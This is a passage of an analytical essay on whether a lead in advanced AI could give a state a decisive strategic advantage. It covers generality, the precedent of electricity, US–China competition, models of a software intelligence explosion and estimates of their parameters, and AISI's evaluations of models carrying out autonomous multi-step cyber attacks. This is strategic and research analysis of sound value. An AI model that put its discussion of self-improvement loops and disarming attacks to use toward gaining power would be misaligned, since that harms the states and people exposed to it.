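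More generally, AI may advance unevenly because some fields provide more feedback than others. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, could take it well beyond human ability in any domain that provides feedback. Mathematics and programming provide plenty, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Brundage predicted that AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of both by the end of 2025, and that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He made no prediction about robotics.

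War provides much less feedback than mathematics. A state cannot rehearse a disarming strike repeatedly against a real enemy, and an AI trained in simulation can learn only what the simulation's designers knew or guessed about that enemy. The leader in AI could therefore be far ahead in the parts of a plan that are easy to check but barely ahead in the part that determines whether it works.

Uneven abilities in an AI system can also favour the leader. If a system counts as AGI only once its weaker abilities match those of skilled humans, its stronger abilities will be well past that level by then. One extreme strength, perhaps in cyber operations, might even give a state a decisive strategic advantage before it had AGI. But the argument from generality would not apply to that advantage, because it would rest on a single weapon that rivals could hope to counter, like any other powerful new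 weapon.

### When the rival has a general system too

A rival with a slightly older general system could also use it in every field, such as finding flaws in its own software, improving its air defences and watching for spies. Suppose this raised its chance of blocking each of the ten routes from 90% to 99%. Its chance of blocking all ten would rise from 35% to 90%. If the leader's better system instead cut the chance for each route to 80%, the rival would block all ten only 11% of the time.

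Generality therefore magnifies a difference between the two sides' systems. A modest edge in each field can add up to a large edge overall, which is a reason to treat artificial general intelligence as an exception. If the two systems are about equally good, however, generality gives neither side an advantage.

Brundage expects other states to be close behind the United States by default, because AI companies are not ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their systems. He thinks their main limit would be the compute they have for adapting and running AI. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. A rival with a nearly equal model but a seventh of the compute could run far fewer copies of it. The rival could defend any one field, but perhaps not all of them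 at once, and the leader could choose where to attack.

### Electricity as a precedent

Electricity and computers were general too, and no state that led in them came to dominate the world. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of an economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. According to Ding and Dafoe, such technologies raise military strength directly, through many separate military uses, and indirectly, by making industry more productive, but both effects take a long time.

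Manufacturers had usable electric generators in the 1870s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899. Their share reached 55% in 1919, and the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor saved little energy. The big gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Military use was also slow. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, yet by 1914 only about half its battle fleet had a system that let one director fire a ship's guns together. Heinrich Hertz discovered the principles behind radar in 1888, but radar became important only in the Second World War.

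People were poor at predicting what electricity would do in war. Many expected rays that would destroy whole armies, and in 1911 a magazine imagined that waves of electricity would have replaced guns by 1950. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but most of the gains came in communications. This supports the claim that a general technology has uses nobody foresaw. The death rays never appeared, though, which is a reason to doubt today's lists of AGI wonder weapons.

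#### Who gained from it

Scholars disagree about whether general technologies narrow the gap between strong and weak states. Daniel Drezner argues that they spread quickly because private firms develop them and the fixed costs are low. Michael Horowitz has suggested that AI might narrow military gaps for similar reasons, though he notes that the cost of compute could keep the best systems out of most countries' reach. Ding and Dafoe argue that laggards do not automatically catch up, because a general technology favours armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers, firms and infrastructure in that technology.

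They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. In 1914 it lost the Battle of Tannenberg, where the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. It lost partly because the Germans could read its messages, which it lacked the equipment and training to encrypt. One of its two main armies there had only 25 telephones. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, excelled at radio intelligence in the same war.

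Ding and Dafoe recognise that Russia may have fallen behind because it was poorer or badly organised. They therefore look at submarines, which appeared in the same period but were not a general technology, and find that Russia came much closer to matching Britain there. The check is sensible but imperfect, because submarines themselves used electric motors and batteries, and counting submarines is easier than judging how well an army communicates. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case supports only limited generalisation.

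If this is right, electricity is a poor precedent both for the view that an AGI lead would be decisive and for the view that it would disappear quickly. Britain's advantage over Russia lasted for decades, and Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. But the advantage came from using electricity widely, which took a long time and gave other states time to respond. Being first to invent something mattered less, as Russia found with jamming.

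### Whether AGI would do the adopting itself

If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects would come around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe, who give this date, caution that general technologies may be spreading faster than they used to, and that some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity could not.

The main reply to their argument is based on autonomy. Electricity spread slowly because people had to invent complementary machines, retrain workers and reorganise factories and fleets. In 1942 the British army created a corps to maintain its electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 the corps had 158,000 members. AGI might be able to train its own mechanics and design the factories around it, which an electric motor could not do. The hope, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, is that AGI would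 automate most or all labour and that large groups of AGI systems working together could massively speed up economic and technological progress.

The reply is persuasive about skills. If AGI can do engineers' work, an army no longer has to wait for universities to train enough engineers. The reply is also somewhat persuasive about complementary inventions, since AGI could help design them. It is weakest where organisations and physical production cause the delay. Dumbacher compares AGI with electricity and early computers, and says it would have military effects only once people had integrated it with hardware or infrastructure, such as fighter jets or pipelines. Officials would still have to approve what the AI proposed, and many would be slow to do so. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite similarly argue that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

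Even if AGI did most of the work of its own adoption, the leader would not necessarily benefit more than its rivals. On Ding and Dafoe's account, Russia fell behind because it lacked electrical engineers and firms. A state in Russia's position that obtained a general AI system, even one a year old, would acquire much of the missing expertise with it. An AGI that could apply itself would thus speed up the leader's gains but also make it easier for others to catch up. They would still differ in how many copies each could run, so compute might matter as electrical industry did before 1914.

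### Where the United States and China lead

If generality already worked as the second premise suggests, the country with the best AI models should be pulling ahead in most other fields. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre doubt that the contest between the United States and China works this way. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* summarises their argument in *The Real AI Race*, which they published in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. They distinguish five races.

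| Race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| To build the most advanced models | Narrow, fragile lead | Best models only months behind |
| To use AI in defence and intelligence | Slow procurement, and no early access to the latest models | State policy moves commercial technology quickly into the military |
| To use AI across the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing | Leads in installing industrial robots |
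| To supply the world's AI infrastructure and standards | Investment goes mainly to wealthy partners | Offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to developing countries |
| To the bottom on safety | Tempted to cut corners | Tempted to cut corners |

Both countries should want to avoid the fifth race, which leaves four worth winning. Kahl and Mitre think the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest. *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly concludes that each country is likely to lead in different parts of AI, because an edge in one part does not automatically carry over to the others.

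These judgements are about AI that still needs people to put it to use. Someone who expects AGI to put itself to use can reply that whoever wins the first race will win the next three. Present conditions cannot settle that question, but so far a lead of several months in today's models has not been enough to produce a lead everywhere else.

The best evidence on individual fields comes from *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan's testimony to a committee of the United States House of Representatives in April 2026. Chan (2026) said that American models had a clear overall lead across a wide range of benchmarks, including mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks that an AI carries out on its own, with China's best models several months or more behind. This broad lead within software fits the argument from generality, but several competing companies share it, so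 it does not show that any one system is ahead in everything.

Outside software, China leads in some areas and trails in others. According to Chan, Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, largely because Chinese companies let anyone download and adapt them. China added more than 540 gigawatts of electricity-generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warned of a power shortage. China's bottleneck is advanced chips, which its factories struggle to make in large numbers without the best foreign equipment.

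Robotics shows both kinds of lead in one industry. Chan ranks American companies first in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots. But he thinks they may struggle to match China in large-scale production, because China already has a deep supply chain for robots, parts of which also serve its electric-car, battery and smartphone industries. One Chinese company, Unitree, said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. An American AGI might design a much better robot, but China would still have an advantage in building it in large numbers unless the AGI could also help the United States build factories and develop suppliers faster.

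## Self-improvement: whether a lead widens by itself

Software can improve faster than a factory, because a company can run a better AI model on the chips it already owns. Some developers expect this to turn a short lead into a lasting one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". AI may speed up AI research, but a rival a few months behind would get the same help a few months later, so faster progress does not by itself make an advantage durable.

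### The feedback loop

Companies improve AI by using more compute or by developing better software, which includes training methods, data and the tools built around a model. If AI systems did all the software research, each improvement would give the company more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether this loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. That would be a software intelligence explosion, and slow chip production would not hold it back.

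They illustrate the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers from two researchers and the third needs eighteen from four. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. An infinite number of them would fit into eight months, which is impossible, so the toy model must fail at some point.

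Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work. I. J. Good left this condition out of his argument for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find.

### The model with fixed compute

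Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of hardware can do.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- R is research effort.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
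- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement, and the higher β is, the faster the returns fall.

Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so A can replace R in the equation. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

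growth rate = k · A^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant that combines c with the amount of hardware. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves; if r equals 1, growth stays exponential; and if r is below 1, growth slows.

Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Progress slows when r is 0.7, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together.

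### Two rivals on the same path

Now suppose that two rivals have the same compute and the same λ, β and k, and that neither learns anything from the other. The leader automates its AI research first, and the follower reaches the same starting level L months later. The follower then repeats the leader's path with a delay of L months. Its software at time t is as good as the leader's was at time t − L, so the capability gap, measured as a ratio, is

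A(t) / A(t − L)

Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader and stays L months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then the factor by which the leader has improved over the last L months. This ratio grows if the leader's percentage growth rate is rising, stays the same if growth is exponential, and shrinks if the rate is falling.

The table shows this for a four-month lead. In all three cases, software efficiency initially grows by 10% a month and λ is 1, but β varies: it is 2, 1 or 0.5.

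| Months since the leader automated its research | Gap if r = 0.5 | Gap if r = 1 | Gap if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.25 |
| 18 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 9 |
| 19 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 25 |

When r is 2, the equation gives infinite efficiency at month 20. That is impossible, so the last column only illustrates acceleration before some limit takes effect. But the table does show that AI improving AI will widen the gap without further help only if r is above 1.

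The calculation leaves out the jump in speed when research is first automated. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the growth rate rose eightfold from 10% a month and growth then stayed exponential, the leader would reach about 25 times its starting level in four months, when the follower would only just have reached that starting level. So automation could open a large gap whatever r is, and r would determine whether the gap later widened or closed.

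#### More compute, leaks and a ceiling

The lead in time does change if the rivals have unequal compute. A leader with m times as much compute can run m times as many AI researchers at any given level of software, and so moves along the path m^λ times as fast. After t months, its lead has grown from L to L + (m^λ − 1)t. If λ is 0.5 and the leader has twice the follower's compute, a four-month lead becomes nine months after a year. With seven times the compute, roughly the ratio of American firms' total compute to that of Chinese firms, the same lead becomes about two years. This last example assumes that each country pools its compute, which neither does.

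None of these figures depends on r. If r is below 1, progress slows, but a leader with m times the follower's compute can still keep a lead in software efficiency, which eventually settles at a factor of m^(r/(1−r)). Twice the compute gives a lasting lead of 2 times if r is 0.5, and 16 times if r is 0.8. If the follower instead had twice the leader's compute and λ were 0.5, it would overtake the leader about 14 months after the leader automated its research, provided the leader had not already hit a limit or used its advantage.

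Leaks through publications, departing staff or theft shorten the lead. If every improvement reached the follower two months after the leader made it, the lead would fall from four months to two. In the example with r = 2, the gap at month 19 would be 9 instead of 25. It would still be widening, because the leader makes more progress in two months as it speeds up. The gap would stop growing only if leaks got faster along with the research.

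A ceiling on software efficiency makes the gap temporary. Suppose r is 2 and software can become at most 100 times as efficient as it was at the start. The leader reaches the ceiling at month 18, when it is nine times as capable as the follower, and the follower reaches it at month 22. The leader is at least four times as capable from month 16 to month 20, so it has four months to use an advantage of that size.

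Real progress would probably slow before it stopped. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so the leader would slow down while the follower was still speeding up. They estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first systems that can fully automate AI research, though they say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. With that much room for progress, the gap between leader and follower could become enormous before it closed.

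Davidson and Houlden give about a 40% chance that, after full automation, software progress alone would deliver at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within four months, and about a 10% chance that it would deliver ten years' worth. The effective compute used to develop AI, which combines hardware with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, so three years of progress correspond to a thousandfold increase. A leader could make that gain before a rival four months behind had automated its own research. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They also assume that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

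### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r under full automation yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative research doubles once, r is 2. Most of their figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
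| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general rests on much weaker evidence, because it compares typical improvements in algorithms with the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

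Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures omit. Improvements made after a model's main training might double r, and so might new abilities that measures of efficiency do not capture. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But hardware also grew during the period, and some of the software progress may have depended on it, so they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion in that case. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

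Davidson and Houlden later chose a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), the economist Tadepalli estimated 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divided the growth of efficiency on fixed tasks by the growth of research staff. He relied mainly on the fall in the compute AI needs to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

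An r of 1.07 technically means an explosion, but a very slow one. With λ at 1, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, the software would be about a thousand times as efficient but improving only about 1.6 times as fast. If efficiency initially doubled every seven months, those ten doublings would take almost five years, and the efficiency gap produced by a four-month lead would rise from a factor of about 1.5 to a little under 2. With r at 3, progress would be about a hundred times as fast after ten doublings, so the size of r matters as well as whether it exceeds 1.

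#### Abilities as well as numbers

The standard model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI has to become both efficient enough to supply more research labour and able to do a growing share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more work.

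He therefore calculates a second ratio, for capability, which must also be above 1. He assumes that an AI can do every research task that takes a skilled person less than a certain time, and uses METR's measurements to estimate how fast that limit is rising. He estimates that each time the limit doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the increase that came from extra hardware, he gets a ratio of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

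Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. The capability estimate may be too generous because it extrapolates from 96 METR tasks of known length, and the time needed to choose a research direction is hard to measure.

### Whether AI research would run short of compute

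AI research requires compute to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of their ideas would go untested. Whitfill and Wu express this objection as a condition on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily extra thinking can replace extra compute.

If σ is above 1, thinking and compute can replace each other fairly easily, and an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, the same condition applies, but with λ reduced to reflect the share of research that depends on compute. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute eventually limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could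 then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace employees, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when chips become cheap relative to salaries, compute can probably stand in for people. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as frontier models, which have grown quickly. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments companies could run, instead of raw compute, σ came out at about zero, which would stop the self-improvement loop.

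The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%. This estimate uses different categories from Whitfill and Wu's assumption, but the contrast shows how little outsiders know about the ratio.

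Eth and Davidson had already suggested several ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute, so AI researchers might learn enough from small tests. They could also find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, or work on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. These suggestions are reasonable, but if only experiments near the frontier are informative, the compute they need grows as the frontier advances, which may cancel the savings from more efficient software.

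Another difficulty is that some algorithms may be useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that software has improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would do nothing until a company had the hardware to use them, and the historical estimates of r would be too high for a world with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected to have more compute. If so, they might have found other improvements had compute stopped growing.

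Tadepalli's model does not resolve the objection either, because it includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments and training. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, a value between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

If two rivals were short of compute for experiments, self-improvement would matter less and hardware would matter more. If they had equal compute, both would slow down and the gap between them would close. If the leader had m times as much compute, its software would eventually be m^(λ/β) times as efficient as its rival's, or seven times as efficient with seven times the compute if λ and β were equal. That advantage might last, but it would come from the leader's additional chips.

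#### The time needed to train a new model

Training the most powerful models can take months, and an AI cannot use an improvement that requires retraining until the training is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight. Davidson estimated elsewhere that retraining would make the transition from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long. Such a delay makes the gap in capability smaller at any given moment and gives rivals longer to respond, though it does not shorten the lead in time.

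### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI already does part of AI research, and its contribution has grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures that were public by September 2026.

| Measure | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in productivity reported by Anthropic staff who use Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's survey of its own staff |
| Gain reported by technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |
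| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8 times | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at making research decisions | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

Most of these figures come from the developers, who benefit if investors think their research is accelerating. The figures also measure different things. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. OpenAI's share grew a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold figure is very likely too high.

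Anthropic has tried to measure automation more systematically. According to Tadepalli, its researchers divided the company's work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. They published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The share rose quickly, but automating a quarter of the work need not speed up the whole very much. If that quarter took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster.

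#### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to test whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must be above 1:

1. How much software improves when research effort grows. They estimate this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
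2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. They estimate this at 6.5.

The condition is therefore met if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, the gain averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

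This conclusion depends on the rate of software progress, which is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of METR's range, the observed gain would be about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. So the loop meets the threshold only under both the fast estimate of software progress and Anthropic's own estimate of productivity.

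The result is compatible with an r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask about present systems, which still depend on people for much of the work, while Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all of it. A loop that is too weak today could become self-sustaining as automation spreads. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that acceleration might not last. AI might greatly improve one part of the software, after which further gains would depend on progress in another. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, using the chip more efficiently can at most double the program's speed.

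#### Being ahead in AI research only

Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration would more likely be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, while improving much more slowly elsewhere. The company's measured efficiency could then accelerate without its general abilities accelerating as much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that once AI can substantially speed up AI research, both AGI and a decisive strategic advantage are close. But a narrow speedup might bring neither, which weakens the step from a software intelligence explosion to such an advantage.

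However, a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far less data, which would help in every field. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even developers who differ only slightly in technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power over the world. Whether a state could turn such a small technical lead into power would depend on how much it could do before its rivals caught up.

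## Speed: acting before rivals can respond

A leader that will lose its lead in four months can still get what it wants if it needs only three. Let C be the leader's conversion time, counted from the day it has a capability in the laboratory to the day it has achieved the effect it is after. Let L be its lead in time. Let K be the further time a rival needs, once it has the same capability, to build a counter. The leader can act before the rival is ready only if

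C < L + K

and it has L + K − C months to spare.

Suppose the leader in AI is four months ahead and wants to shut down a rival's military networks. Its AI needs one month to find the flaws and carry out the attack. The rival will need four months to get an equally good AI and two more to find and fix the same flaws, so the leader succeeds with five months to spare. Now suppose the same leader wants a fleet of new drones, which will take 36 months to test, build and bring into service. Once the rival has caught up in AI, it needs 12 months to build jammers and interceptors, so its counter is ready after 16 months, 20 months before the fleet.

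The atomic bomb let the United States act before Japan could respond, because Japan had no bomb and no defence. It would have been harder to do the same against the Soviet Union, because the American stockpile didn't reach the air force's minimum until the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The condition overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes that the rival cannot start on a countermeasure until it has matched the leader's AI. Some countermeasures need no AI. For example, a rival that sees the danger coming can disconnect its computers from the internet early.

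A project that was too slow can finish before rivals respond if both sides speed up equally. If AI made testing, building and countering s times as fast for both sides, but the lead stayed at four months, the drone leader would have 4 + (12 − 36)/s months to spare, which is positive when s is above 6. Much of the dispute about speed is over whether the lead would stay the same while everything else got faster.

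### A century of weapons in a decade

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument from speed in 2024. It has four steps:

1. A state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best humans and working day and night.
2. If they worked on weapons, they could get through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
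3. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is enough to destroy a large army at little cost, as the 1991 Gulf War showed.
4. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq.

He imagines an army going from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Robots would also automate the factories, so the leader would produce more weapons than its rivals as well as better ones. He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed rival. If progress were fast enough, a lead of only months might suffice, perhaps through hacking alone. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

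The numbers are only partly consistent. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the historical pace, so a one-year lead would be worth ten years of weapons progress, and matching the 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War would take a lead of two to three years. A four-month lead would be worth a little over three years of progress. For it to be worth 20 to 30 years, weapons progress would have to run at 60 to 90 times its historical pace.

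Speed would also hurt a defender who plans slowly. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond where it was expected to be when that submarine retired. No navy can replace its fleet that quickly, so K would be very long, and even a leader that converted slowly might finish first. The case is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues say there are still very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

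### The Gulf War comparison

By Aschenbrenner's figures, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991, the coalition had no advantage in numbers, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights made the difference. The comparison is useful because an accumulation of ordinary improvements was enough to win this decisively.

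In the 1991 Gulf War, however, the coalition's lead was in weapons it already owned and had trained its crews to use. Even so, it spent over five months moving forces to the Gulf and more than five weeks bombing before the ground attack. A lead in superintelligence would begin in laboratories. Treating the two leads as equivalent assumes the point in dispute, which is that a laboratory lead can be turned into military capability in almost no time.

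Iraq was also an unusually easy opponent. It had no nuclear weapons and no great power fighting on its side, and its army was worse trained than the coalition's, so some of the success credited to technology was due to training. In an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger draws the narrower lesson from the 2003 Iraq War that armed forces unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. He expects AGI to widen the gap between such forces and the best ones, but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks AGI. A rival one year behind in superintelligence would resemble Iraq even less, because a year later it would have superintelligence too.

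The coalition's aim was also limited. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it still could not impose the kind of government it wanted, and Weisiger points out that a shortage of military power was not the reason. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can win a campaign with few losses. World domination would take many campaigns, some of them against nuclear powers.

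### Gradual progress

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo tried to reach a similar conclusion without one, supposing only an industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He compared states using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead would be enough at 10 times the pace, and a lead of about four months at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies. He thought the leader could keep its lead because spying and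 leaks would not speed up as much as research.

Nobody can test a war between 1939 and 1910, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. He later found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew the claim about keeping a lead because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower picks up ten ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower picks up a hundred ideas a year, and the same 30-idea gap is less than four months.

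Two rivals on the same path stay the same time apart even as both speed up. But Kokotajlo argues that this gap shrinks if most new ideas are public, because those ideas help both rivals advance.

L then falls along with C and K in the condition for acting in time. The drone leader that was 20 months too late at the ordinary pace would be two months too late at ten times the pace, and no amount of further acceleration would let it act in time.

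Kokotajlo's estimate of at least a 30% chance of a decisive strategic advantage therefore loses much of its support. However, he still thought a short lead would be enough for a project that managed to keep it, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably keep its lead. So it matters how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. There is weak evidence that leads are shrinking. In 2026, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrowing could have other causes, such as heavier spending by the followers.

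### Attacks on computer networks

Of all the military uses of AI, cyber operations are probably the one the leader could put into practice fastest. The attack is software, so the leader does not have to build a factory or train a new regiment before using it.

AISI tests this on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model had completed it for the first time. A newer version of the model did better within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions faced a weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*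 (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
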